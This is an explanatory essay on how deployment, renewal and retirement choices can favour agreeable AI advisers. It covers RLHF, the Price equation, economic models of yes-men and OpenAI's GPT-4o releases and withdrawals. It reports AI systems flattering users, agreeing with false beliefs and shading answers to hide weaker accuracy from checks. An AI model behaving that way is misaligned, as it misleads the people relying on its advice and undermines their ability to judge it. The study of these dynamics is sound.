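# How deployment and retirement decisions select for agreeable AI advisers

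## What it means to select for an agreeable adviser

Companies and government departments now take advice from AI systems, which summarise evidence, assess risks and comment on plans. People in those institutions decide which systems to adopt, keep paying for or switch off. An adviser is agreeable if its advice leans towards the views of the people it advises more than the evidence warrants. Developers can make a system agreeable by how they train it, and researchers have studied that route closely. Institutions' decisions about which systems to use might also favour agreeable advisers, even if nobody trained any system to please, but whether they do is an open question.

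Suppose a bank tries out two AI advisers on loan applications. Both spot the same problems, and their default estimates are equally accurate. The first writes that a borrower will probably miss payments within a year, while the second writes that cash flow may be tight in some months and puts the default estimate in an annex. Loan officers have usually met the borrower and want the deal to go through, so they find the second adviser easier to work with, and more branches renew it. Three years later, most of the bank's loan advice comes from the second adviser, and loan officers hear less bad news than they used to, even though neither developer has changed its system.

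### How developers train a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a neural network that learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model that can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. Next, in instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers. People or existing models write those examples, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing an overly flattering update to GPT-4o.

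The next step is preference tuning. People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they like better, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score answers to match those picks. In the widely used Bradley-Terry version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Developers then adjust the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. They can also add other signals, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks OpenAI has used from people using ChatGPT.

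*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters tend to prefer answers matching a user's views. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual technical name for preference tuning.) In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this tendency makes a chatbot more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Under light tuning, agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher, on average, than correcting ones. Such score gaps were common in their experiments. The effect nearly disappears when the starting model favors the right answer so strongly that it hardly ever agrees with the false one.

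### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. It is hard to tell when an agreeable answer has done harm, and *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test with three conditions, all of which a response must meet. First, the user has given a cue, such as a stated belief, a leading question or a claim to expertise. Second, the response shifts towards that cue. Third, the shift does harm, for example because the response drops a caveat, leaves a shaky premise unchallenged or sounds surer than the evidence allows. The bank's gentler adviser can meet all three without writing a false sentence. The loan officer's enthusiasm is the cue, the soft wording is the shift, and the harm is that an officer who skips the annex never sees the likely default.

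Politeness alone does not meet the test. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that courteous, cooperative dialogue can look like sycophancy and still do good. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates "substantive" sycophancy, where a model gives way on the matter itself, from the "social" kind, such as excess praise or validation, which may leave the model's judgement unchanged. Researchers broadly agree that the substantive kind is bad, but whether the social kind is bad depends on the setting. A doctor, for example, can deliver a grim diagnosis kindly.

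Agreeing with a user because the evidence supports them is not sycophancy. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model, which gives 6 when asked neutrally, answers 5, that is sycophancy. If the user believes the answer is 6 and the model says 6, the user is right. Both replies repeat the user's number, so they look alike. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for a difference inside several open models. They averaged the models' internal activity over examples of each behaviour and found distinct patterns for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. When they strengthened the pattern for sycophantic agreement, the model agreed with false claims more often, with little change in the other two behaviours. Most of this work used sums and simple facts, although the separation also held on two harder benchmarks. Because praise and sycophantic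 agreement can vary separately, rejecting an adviser that praises users too much may do nothing to screen out one that agrees with their mistakes.

Obeying instructions also differs from sycophancy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's document on how its models should behave, includes defaults that users or developers can override. A lawyer who asks for the strongest case for one side gets a one-sided brief, and she knows what it leaves out. The same brief would be sycophantic if she had asked for a balanced opinion and the model favored one side because it inferred she hoped that side would win. The distinction is less clear when the person giving the instruction is not the reader. An adviser that obeys a manager's instruction to keep bad news out of the board's summary gives the board agreeable advice.

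### The three decisions and who makes them

An institution can favour one adviser over another when it adopts, funds or retires a system. Several people usually hold these powers, and they want different things.

The developer first decides which models to release and which to withdraw. Staff at OpenAI, for instance, weigh test scores, safety checks, the impressions of expert testers and the reactions of a small group of users who try a new version first. The customer then chooses from the models available. In a company, a purchasing or technology department may sign the contract, a head of department may pay for it out of a yearly budget, and employees decide every day whether to open the tool. In government, an agency may buy the system, a legislature or finance ministry may control the money, and a minister or agency head may order staff to stop using it.

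Each of these choosers applies a retention rule, written or unwritten, to decide whether to keep or drop an adviser. The rule depends a good deal on the chooser. Loan officers who earn commission on each deal have reason to like soft wording, while the bank's risk department, which has to explain the losses, has reason to dislike it. Two banks that differ only in who signs the renewal could therefore make opposite choices between the same two advisers.

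### Selection and training in one equation

Selection means a change in which advisers are in use that comes from choosing among them and leaves each one as it was. Training means any process that changes how a given model behaves. Both can make the average adviser more agreeable, and an observer who sees only the average cannot tell them apart. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, derived an equation that separates the two. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in this form:

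Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the trait of interest, for example the percentage of adverse findings an adviser softens. The renewal weight w is an adviser's business in the next round divided by its business now, so an adviser with a weight of 0.6 goes from ten contracts to six. A bar marks an average over all advisers, weighted by market share, and Δ marks a change from one round to the next.

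The first term on the right measures selection. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when advisers that soften more also tend to keep or gain more business. Dividing by the average weight w̄ removes the effect of the whole market growing or shrinking. The second term measures changes in the advisers themselves. Δz is the change in how much a given adviser softens, and E(wΔz) averages those changes, weighting each adviser by the business it carries into the next round. If nobody retrains the advisers, every Δz is zero, and so is the second term.

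Take four advisers with equal market shares, and suppose that customers renew the softer ones more.

| Adverse findings softened | Renewal weight | Share at the start | Share after one round | Share after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 25% | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 25% | 22.2% | 8.4% |
| 30% | 1.0 | 25% | 27.8% | 25.7% |
| 40% | 1.2 | 25% | 33.3% | 63.9% |

At the start, the average adviser softens 25% of adverse findings, and the average weight is 0.9. Dividing the covariance of 2.5 by the average weight gives about 2.8, so the average softening rate rises to 27.8% after one round. After five rounds it reaches about 35.1%, even though no individual adviser has changed its behavior.

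*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) shows that the covariance equals the slope of the best-fitting straight line relating w to z, multiplied by the variance of z. In the example, each extra percentage point of softening raises the renewal weight by 0.02 and the variance is 125, so the covariance is again 2.5. Selection therefore requires choosers who respond to the trait and advisers who differ in it. If all four advisers softened 25% of findings, customers' choices could not change the average, however much they liked softening. For the same reason, selection alone cannot raise the average above 40%, the level of the softest adviser on the market.

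Some mathematicians and biologists consider the equation empty because it follows from definitions and is true of any change. Gardner accepts that it predicts nothing but values it as a general definition of selection. Frank adds that the equation alone cannot show how a population will change over several rounds. The 35.1% figure also assumes that the renewal weights stay fixed for five rounds, but real customers might change their minds after one or two bad loans.

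*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how firms with weaker products often imitate stronger ones, as TikTok's rivals did with short addictive videos. Suppose the developer of the adviser that softens 10% loses contracts and retrains it to match the 40% adviser. Its Δz is 30 points. Averaged over the four advisers and weighted by renewals, that adds 5 points to the second term, so the average after one round is 32.8% instead of 27.8%. The extra 5 points count as training, but the developer retrained the adviser because of the renewals. Renewals can also affect training without the developer planning it. An adviser with more users collects more of the ratings that its developer uses to train the next version, and some of those users chose it because it was gentle.

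Training can also work against selection. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection*, describes populations in which the two terms cancel and the average does not change. In the example, developers would have to cut softening by about 2.8 percentage points per adviser in the first round to keep the average at 25%. A laboratory could therefore reduce sycophancy in every model it makes without the advice customers receive becoming any blunter.

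Preference tuning follows the same algebra, but the selection is among candidate answers instead of advisers. Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in a chatbot's rate of agreement equals the covariance between agreement and a weight that grows with the reward score, divided by the average weight. This is the first term of the Price equation. A developer who fixes how raters choose among answers does not change how customers choose among models.

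### The claim and its main rival

The claim is that decisions to adopt, fund and retire advisers favour the agreeable ones even when nothing in the training does. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a broad version of this claim in 2023. He argued that natural selection applies to AI systems because they vary, new versions resemble old ones and some spread faster than others. He listed merely appearing useful to the user among the traits that could help a system spread, and he warned of models that act as a "yes man". But he attributed this behaviour to training, in which people reward a model for saying what they already think is right. His main concern was selfish behaviour by future AI agents, so his paper offers a general argument for selection but little evidence about advice.

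In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) compare AI companies to people deciding "who gets hired for the future workforce for all of humanity". An appendix to the web version, Forethought's *AI character is a big deal*, describes a hypothetical head of state who asks her AI chief of staff to plan the seizure of part of an allied country. A sycophantic system calls the plan brave and gets to work, while a better one tells her that the idea has major problems. Which system she would have depends partly on competition. MacAskill and Davidson discuss the objection that profit, user satisfaction and public approval will determine the character of AI systems whatever their designers intend, and may produce "sycophantic AIs, too".

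They answer that objection with the main argument against the claim. Competitive pressure is real, they argue, but it leaves companies room to choose. Companies with very different cultures succeed, and the leading chatbots already differ in character. If AI advances quickly, markets may not have time to eliminate choices that make only a small or moderate difference to profits. An adviser's pushback may mildly annoy users, but not enough to make them switch. People's expectations of AI also depend on the systems they have already used, so a public used to frank advisers might keep demanding them.

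In the four-adviser example, "loose" selection might mean renewal weights of 0.97, 0.99, 1.01 and 1.03. The average would then rise by a quarter of a percentage point in the first round and reach only 26.2% after five. A new model or a change of policy could easily outweigh a drift that small. The argument from history is less reassuring, since it works in both directions. MacAskill and Davidson note that earlier choices also affect which training data companies collect, and that one generation of AI systems will help to develop the next. A market that began by rewarding soft answers could therefore keep rewarding them.

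The dispute is largely about how much an adviser's chance of renewal rises with its agreeableness when accuracy is held fixed. Accuracy must be held fixed because a chooser who is usually right will hear agreement from good advisers and will keep them for good reasons. Price, speed and general ability must be held fixed too. If the most capable models were also the most agreeable, customers who cared only about capability would still make the average adviser more agreeable.

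The claim would be supported if choosers preferred the more agreeable of two equally accurate advisers, or dropped an adviser after an unwelcome finding that later proved correct. It would be weakened if renewals depended on accuracy and not on agreement, or if choosers paid extra for dissent. A market in which advisers hardly differ in agreeableness would also count against it, regardless of what choosers prefer. The test is hard to run because accuracy often becomes clear only years after the renewal. Formal models of advice suggest that this delay can lead even a chooser who wants only the truth to keep the adviser that agrees.

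## Why an institution that wants accurate advice may keep the adviser that agrees with it

A bank's credit committee is 80% sure that a borrower will repay, and it asks an adviser for a second opinion. The committee thinks the adviser is equally likely to be good, meaning always right, or poor, meaning right 60% of the time. It doesn't value agreement for its own sake and only wants to find out which kind of adviser it has.

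Suppose the adviser agrees with the committee and predicts repayment. A good adviser would predict repayment 80% of the time and a poor one 56% of the time. The 56% is made up of 48% from correctly reading borrowers who repay (0.8 × 0.6) and 8% from misreading borrowers who default (0.2 × 0.4). The prediction therefore raises the chance that the committee has a good adviser from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.56), or 59%. A good adviser would predict default 20% of the time and a poor one 44%, so a prediction of default would lower the chance to 31%. If the committee keeps an adviser only if it thinks the adviser is more likely good than poor, it will keep this one if it agreed and drop it if it disagreed.

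The committee has reasoned correctly. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, applied the same logic to news outlets. Readers who are unsure of an outlet's quality think better of it when its reports fit what they already believed, so an outlet that cares about its reputation slants its reports towards those beliefs. This can make everyone, including readers, worse off. In the model, outlets slant their reports less when readers get independent evidence of what really happened, and competition between separately owned outlets can also reduce slant.

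Independent evidence also helps the bank. If the committee waits to see whether the borrower repays, an adviser that answered correctly has a 1/(1 + 0.6), or 62.5%, chance of being good, whether it predicted repayment or default. A wrong answer proves the adviser is poor. The committee no longer has reason to rate an adviser more highly just for agreeing with it.

A third kind of adviser always predicts repayment because the committee expects it. The table shows how often each kind would survive a single review if the committee did not know the third kind existed.

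| Adviser | Kept if the review comes before the outcome | Kept if the review comes after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 100% |
| Poor but honest | 56% | 60% |
| Always predicts repayment | 100% | 80% |

If the committee reviews its adviser before the outcome is known, a yes-man is more likely to be renewed than an adviser that never makes a mistake. In Price equation terms, agreement and renewal covary even though the committee cares only about accuracy. Repeated reviews make the problem worse. A yes-man would agree five times in a row, which would leave the committee 86% sure that it had a good adviser. A good adviser would typically agree four times and dissent once, which would leave the committee only 65% sure.

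Agreement would be less likely to mislead a committee that expected some advisers to be yes-men. If advisers were split equally among the three kinds, agreement would raise the chance that an adviser is good only from 33% to 34%, and dissent would lower it to 31%. The bias toward agreeable advisers is strongest when the people choosing don't allow for yes-men.

### Judging an adviser against one's own opinion

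Sometimes nobody ever learns the right answer, so the evaluator has only an opinion to judge by. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that such subjective evaluation gives workers a reason to conform to their supervisor's views. *Why Yes Men*, an Overcoming Bias blog post about the paper, explains this with a boss who wants to estimate a number, such as the best value for a design parameter. A worker can estimate it better by working harder, but the boss can judge him only against her own rougher estimate, so she pays him more the closer he comes to it. If he has no idea what she thinks, his best way to get close to her estimate is to find the truth. Once he picks up a hint, he can earn more by forecasting her opinion instead. If he estimates 40 and hears that she favours 60, he will report something nearer 60.

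Prendergast found that workers' desire to conform is likely to make decisions more centralised, and that firms may do best to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest, even though that pay is meant to make them work. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that under an optimally designed contract, the worker both makes the effort and reports truthfully. That solves the problem for employers who write such contracts, but an employee deciding whether to use a chatbot again doesn't write one.

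This kind of evaluation can favour agreement even when advisers don't respond to incentives. Suppose an institution scores several AI advisers by how far their estimates fall from its own. An adviser that always averages its own estimate with the institution's will halve its measured error on every question, whatever the correct answer is. Its answers may also be more accurate, since averaging two rough estimates often helps. But the institution's estimate already has half the weight in each answer, so if the institution averages that answer with its own estimate again, its estimate will have three quarters of the weight.

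In Prendergast's model, a sensible boss would hide her opinion until the worker had finished. Overcoming Bias points out that real bosses usually make their opinions clear, and suggests that they do so because most have bosses of their own, who think less of a manager whose staff disagree with him. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why a manager might prefer an agreeable adviser even if he suspected that it was wrong. People who consult chatbots also reveal their opinions, often in the question itself.

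### Advisers who fear looking biased

An institution that sees how its decisions turn out may still distrust an honest adviser. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a foreign policy analyst during the Cold War who favours better relations with Cuba but is not soft on communism. If she says what she thinks, her government may start to suspect her sympathies and discount her advice on everything else. She may therefore recommend a hard line she does not believe in, so that the government will listen to her later.

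In the formal version, an adviser receives a noisy signal about whether the true state is 0 or 1 and announces one of them. The decision maker always observes the true state afterward. Good advisers want what the decision maker wants, while biased ones always push for 1. Suppose signals are right three quarters of the time, half of all advisers are good and report their signals honestly, and the rest always announce 1. An adviser who announces 0 must then be good. An adviser who announces 1 loses standing even if she turns out to be right, because every biased adviser would have said the same. The chance that she is good falls from 50% to 43% if she is right and to 20% if she is wrong.

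If future advice matters enough compared with the present decision, communication fails completely. Good advisers announce 0 so often that the announcement carries little information, and biased advisers gain less from announcing 1 because nobody believes them. Morris points out that this failure is certain only when the present decision is relatively unimportant. Watching for bias also leads biased advisers to tell the truth sometimes, to protect their reputations, and helps the decision maker learn whom to trust. Whether these benefits outweigh the lost honesty depends on the case.

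In Morris's model, the safe answer is the one that clears the adviser of suspicion, which may not be what the decision maker believes. The model's decision maker starts with no view about the state. The argument also requires that everyone know which way a biased adviser would lean, and that the evidence be noisy and impossible to verify. An adviser who could later prove what she had seen would have a reason to be honest. Chen and Ishida (2015) identified circumstances in which unbiased experts instead protect their reputations by deliberately taking the "politically incorrect" position, so an adviser's bluntness doesn't prove that she is honest.

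### Checking the answers that surprise

Institutions can check some of an adviser's answers without waiting to see what happens. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, found that the pattern of checking can determine whether a company gains by making its model exaggerate or flatter.

Their user has a question in a field where she does not know how reliable the model is. The company advertises what the model does best, perhaps a score of 96% on graduate-level mathematics, which tells her little about tax law. Suppose she expects a deduction to be worth about $100, and the company shares this prior belief. The model receives a noisy signal of the true value and forms its best estimate by moving part of the way from the prior to the signal:

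estimate = prior + β × (signal − prior)

The weight β lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the signal is more precise. If the signal points to $120, a model with a β of 0.97 estimates $119.40 and a model with a β of 0.3 estimates $106. The user does not know whether her model is as precise as advertised or weaker. The company wants the weaker model's answers to look like the advertised model's, and it chooses in advance how the weaker model turns its estimates into answers. The user knows this policy, and the setup does not reward the company for agreeing with her.

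Cheng and Reshidi call an answer sycophantic if it is closer to the prior than the model's own best estimate is, and exaggerated if it is farther away. When the weaker model estimates $106, an answer of $103 is sycophantic and an answer of $110 is exaggerated.

The company's best policy is the one that minimises this loss:

loss = D(Q‖P) + D₀ × E[α] + E[α × (r − T)²]/(2v)

T is the model's estimate and r is its answer, both measured from the prior, and α is the probability that the user checks the answer. E is the average over all the answers the model might give. D(Q‖P) measures how much the distribution of the model's answers differs from the advertised model's. If the advertised model often gave bold answers and this one rarely did, the user would have reason to be suspicious before checking any of them.

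The rest of the loss comes from the damage done by checks, meaning the fall in the user's log odds that she is using the advertised model. D₀ is the average damage from a check on an honest answer. Such checks do damage because a weaker model's honest answers tend to land farther from the truth. The final term is the extra damage from moving the answer away from the estimate. It grows with the square of the distance, and it is larger when v, the uncertainty the advertised model would still have, is small. With β at 0.3 and an advertised value of 0.97, the figures in Cheng and Reshidi's numerical example, D₀ is about 9.6, enough to turn even odds into odds of more than 14,000 to 1 against.

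Honest reporting never minimises the loss, however the user checks, because a very small distortion brings a gain roughly proportional to its size, while the penalty depends on the square of its size and is therefore much smaller.

Theorem 1 covers a user who checks every answer with the same probability. The company's best policy is then to multiply every departure from the prior by a fixed number, which is smaller the more she checks but stays above one even if she checks every answer. In the numerical example, this number is about 1.80 if she never checks, 1.19 if she checks a quarter of answers and 1.06 if she checks them all. The $106 estimate would become an answer of about $110.80, $107.10 or $106.40, respectively.

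This result appears to contradict Gentzkow and Shapiro, for whom conforming makes a source look better. The results differ because the pattern of a good source's answers depends on the type of question. When the question is whether a borrower will repay, a good adviser names the likelier outcome 80% of the time, compared with 56% for a poor one that passes on its noisy readings. When the question asks for a number, a good adviser relies less on the prior, so its answers are more spread out, and an adviser can look good by giving answers far from the prior. Kim and Ryu (2003), in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, had already argued that people may defy instructions to make others believe that their own information is accurate.

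The bank example also depends on the poor adviser reporting only its own reading of the borrower and ignoring the committee's 80% estimate. If it took that estimate into account, it would still put the chance of repayment at 73% after a bad reading, so its honest best guess would always be repayment. Only a good adviser would then ever predict default, so disagreement would indicate quality. An institution that asks for an adviser's own reading therefore has a different reason to trust agreement from one that asks for an overall judgement.

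Theorem 2 covers users who check surprising answers more often than expected ones. Answers near the prior have an advantage because they are less likely to expose the model's weakness. The company still tries to match the advertised model's spread of answers, but it discounts each answer by a factor of e^(−D₀α). In the numerical example, an answer that the user checks a quarter of the time counts about 9% as much as one she never checks. If this discount puts more weight near the prior than honest answers would, every optimal policy is sycophantic for some answers.

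Cheng and Reshidi computed the model's best policy when a user never checks answers that match her expectations and checks very surprising ones about a quarter of the time. That policy was sycophantic for about 85% of the model's estimates and exaggerated the rest. If the user instead checked a quarter of all answers, however surprising they were, the model would exaggerate every time.

Theorem 3 covers any range of estimates in which users are more likely to check more surprising answers. Once the advertised precision is high enough, every optimal policy is sycophantic throughout that range. When the advertised precision is nearly perfect, any error that a check reveals is very damaging, so the company minimises the probability of a check multiplied by the average squared error it would reveal. Suppose the model's estimate is 10 units above the prior and its remaining uncertainty contributes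 100 to the squared error. The user checks an answer 10 units above the prior with probability 30%, and an answer 9 units above it with probability 28%. The product is 0.30 × 100, or 30, for the honest answer of 10, and 0.28 × 101, or about 28.3, for an answer of 9, so the company prefers the answer nearer to what the user expected.

The theory assumes that people check surprising answers more than others. If answers were honest, surprising ones would more often come from the better model, so a user who wanted only a good estimate would have less reason to check them. Checking them more makes sense if the stakes rise quickly enough as answers become more surprising. An official who is blamed only when advice leads her away from standard practice has good reason to check advice that departs from it and accept the rest unchecked.

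The predictions about different topics are harder to use, because a bigger gap between the model's advertised and actual precision does not always mean more sycophancy. Sycophancy fades when the model is nearly as precise as advertised, and also when it has almost no information about the topic. The numerical example has a very large gap and should not be taken as typical.

In this theory the company builds the shading into the model, so the change counts as training, but the pressure to make it comes from the need to keep users. Cheng and Reshidi justify the company's aim by describing a user who gathers evidence over many questions and leaves once she is convinced that the model is worse than advertised. If customers chose among finished models in the same way, models that happened to shade their surprising answers could last longer, even if no company had planned it.

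### When a like-minded adviser is the right choice

An adviser may agree with a leader because the two want the same things, and keeping that adviser can be sensible. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who must match a decision to an unknown number between 0 and 1. She has one rough signal of her own. She can consult a loyalist, who wants almost what she wants but has worse information, an expert, who has better information but wants her decision to be some distance from the true number, or both. Neither adviser can prove what he knows.

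A biased adviser lies only if the lie serves him. Suppose he wants the decision to be 0.1 higher than the leader does. He gains from a false report only if it raises the decision by less than 0.2, which is twice his bias. A lie that raises it by 0.05 brings it closer to what he wants, but one that raises it by 0.3 overshoots by 0.2, which is worse for him than the 0.1 shortfall if he tells the truth.

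A second adviser can therefore make the first less honest. When the leader hears more reports, each one moves her decision less, so a lie is less likely to push it past the decision the adviser wants. If all the signals are equally good, an expert stays honest up to a bias of 1/8 when she consults him alone, but only up to 1/10 when she also hears from another honest adviser. An expert with a bias of 0.11 is thus reliable only when consulted alone. Two honest advisers would still be better than one. The leader's average squared error is 1/18 with only her own signal, 1/24 with one honest adviser and 1/30 with two.

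The leader does best to consult both advisers when both have small biases and advice is easy to get. When the expert's bias is moderate, she should drop the loyalist, who is like-minded but less informed, so that the expert will stay honest. She should choose the loyalist over the expert only when the expert's bias exceeds 1/8, because the expert will then no longer be honest and his reports will be worthless to her.

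Migrow and his co-authors match these patterns to political appointments. Barack Obama kept Robert Gates, George W. Bush's defence secretary, although the two administrations differed greatly over Iraq. Jimmy Carter distrusted Washington and relied on associates from Georgia who had no experience of national politics. Boris Johnson gave a central role to Dominic Cummings, a fellow supporter of Brexit, and Migrow and his colleagues regard that choice as a mistake. These cases illustrate the theory but are weak tests of it, because under the theory the best choice can be the expert, the loyalist or both, depending on biases that nobody can measure precisely.

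The loyalist in this model shares the leader's aims, and he is worth appointing because he reports his signal truthfully even when it contradicts hers. That makes him different from an agreeable adviser. A leader who replaces an expert with a loyalist may want honest advice or may want to stop hearing bad news, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. The loyalist's behaviour after the appointment is better evidence of her motive than the appointment itself, especially whether he ever tells her that she is wrong.

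### Where agreement should pay

Across these models, agreement helps an adviser most when outcomes arrive late or never, when surprising answers get most of the checks, and when the person receiving the advice also judges it. Bank lending can involve all three. Loans take years to fail, so a committee that reviews its advisers annually will often decide whether to keep them before it knows the outcomes. If the adviser predicts default and the committee refuses the loan, nobody learns whether the borrower would have repaid, and the adviser's standing stays at 31%. If the adviser predicts repayment, the bank lends and eventually finds out. Even a committee that waited for the outcome of every loan would keep a perfect adviser only 80% of the time, because it could never confirm the warnings it had heeded, and it would keep an adviser that always predicted repayment just as often.

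Uneven checking can hide an agreeable adviser's errors even when the truth is available. A lending committee might send every warning to a second analyst but accept every reassurance without checking it. If an honest but poor adviser gives many false warnings, the analyst will catch them. An adviser that always predicts repayment is wrong about one borrower in five, but the analyst never checks its predictions because it never gives a warning.

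The penalty for disagreeing also depends on who judges the adviser. A committee that was 95% sure of repayment would put the chance of a good adviser at only 11% after hearing a prediction of default, so the most confident committees penalize disagreement most. A reviewer with no opinion about the borrower would expect good and poor advisers alike to predict repayment half the time, and so would learn nothing about an adviser's quality from which outcome it predicted. Auditors are not judged independently in this way when the company whose accounts they check also hires them. But an independent reviewer does not solve Morris's problem. If the reviewer suspected that some developers made their systems pessimistic to avoid blame for bad loans, a correct warning would still count against the adviser that gave it.

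## How OpenAI released, withdrew and retired versions of GPT-4o

In the formal models, advisers gain most from agreeing when the person receiving the advice judges it straight away. ChatGPT's users do this whenever they rate an answer or decide whether to come back, and OpenAI uses their reactions to help decide which models to release. Its handling of GPT-4o shows how this process can go wrong and how it can correct itself.

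OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). During that time the company released several versions under the same name. Between April 2025 and February 2026, it released a version that flattered users and withdrew that version within days, then replaced GPT-4o, brought it back and finally retired it. Training shaped every version, but people at OpenAI also chose which ones to offer users.

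### How the April 2025 update won

By April 2025, OpenAI was treating the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week as an important measure of success. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each built slightly differently. Staff picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then ran A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get a new version and staff compare their reactions with those of users on the old one. Users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

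HH also went through a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway and completed the rollout on April 25.

OpenAI gave a similar account in its May 2 post-mortem. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the update had done well in every formal test. OpenAI launched it because the users who tried it had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, while three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, the company overruled a specific warning about sycophancy.

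The flattery itself came from training. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and had also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Training doesn't explain why HH reached the public and the other candidates didn't. Suppose the old version agreed with users' mistakes 10% of the time and three finalists did 12%, 14% and 22% of the time. The finalists average 16%, so training would have raised the rate by 6 percentage points on average, and choosing the most agreeable finalist would have added another 6. The real split is unknown. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so its staff may not have known how sycophantic each candidate was, and they may have chosen HH partly because it was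 more capable.

The A/B test was a poor check on this kind of training because it relied on some of the same evidence. OpenAI judged HH by side-by-side preferences, usage and thumbs-up clicks, and it had also trained HH partly on thumbs-up clicks. Someone told that her business plan is brilliant can approve of the answer within seconds but may take a year to find out that the plan was bad.

### A rollback to another flattering version

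Many of OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH once it was public. They complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began to restore an earlier version.

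*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which gave OpenAI's first explanation for the gap between the test and the public reaction, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not allow for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may like praise at first but find it irritating after several days. The people in the test and the public critics may also have had different tastes, since people who complain on social media are not a random sample of users. In either case, HH won its test but lasted only three days after the full rollout, which counts against the idea that flattery always helps keep a model in use.

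But the rollback removed less flattery than it seemed to. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than the versions before it, and going back further would have meant losing those improvements along with the flattery.

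In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was imperfect measurements or testers' impressions and A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some volunteers try updates early and announce even subtle changes. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

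### The return of GPT-4o in August 2025

On August 4, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It was still tracking whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, which it took as a sign that ChatGPT was useful to them.

Return visits are ambiguous evidence of that, because a company that counts only return visits can't tell whether its customers are satisfied or dependent. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. They found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since people who were already struggling may have turned to ChatGPT more.

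Three days later, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. OpenAI presented the switch as a technical advance and removed other models at the same time, so the decision was not simply a judgement on GPT-4o's agreeableness. But it still moved hundreds of millions of people to a less agreeable adviser.

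Many users complained on Reddit almost at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose author credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Others had lost a tool they used for work. The following Sunday, Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back and that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models people depended on. Paying customers regained access. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman also said the company would decide when to retire the model by watching how many people used it.

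This was selection without retraining. OpenAI put an existing model back into use because some users objected to losing it. OpenAI had taken about as long to reverse itself in April, when vocal users complained that ChatGPT flattered them too much.

The August protesters had several reasons. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o between August 6 and 14. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks, and 6% did both. Some users found GPT-5 less creative or disliked its manner, and one remarked that "a lot of smart people are assholes". Lai also found that anger at losing the choice of model helped turn individual complaints into a protest about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, when ChatGPT had about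 700 million weekly users.

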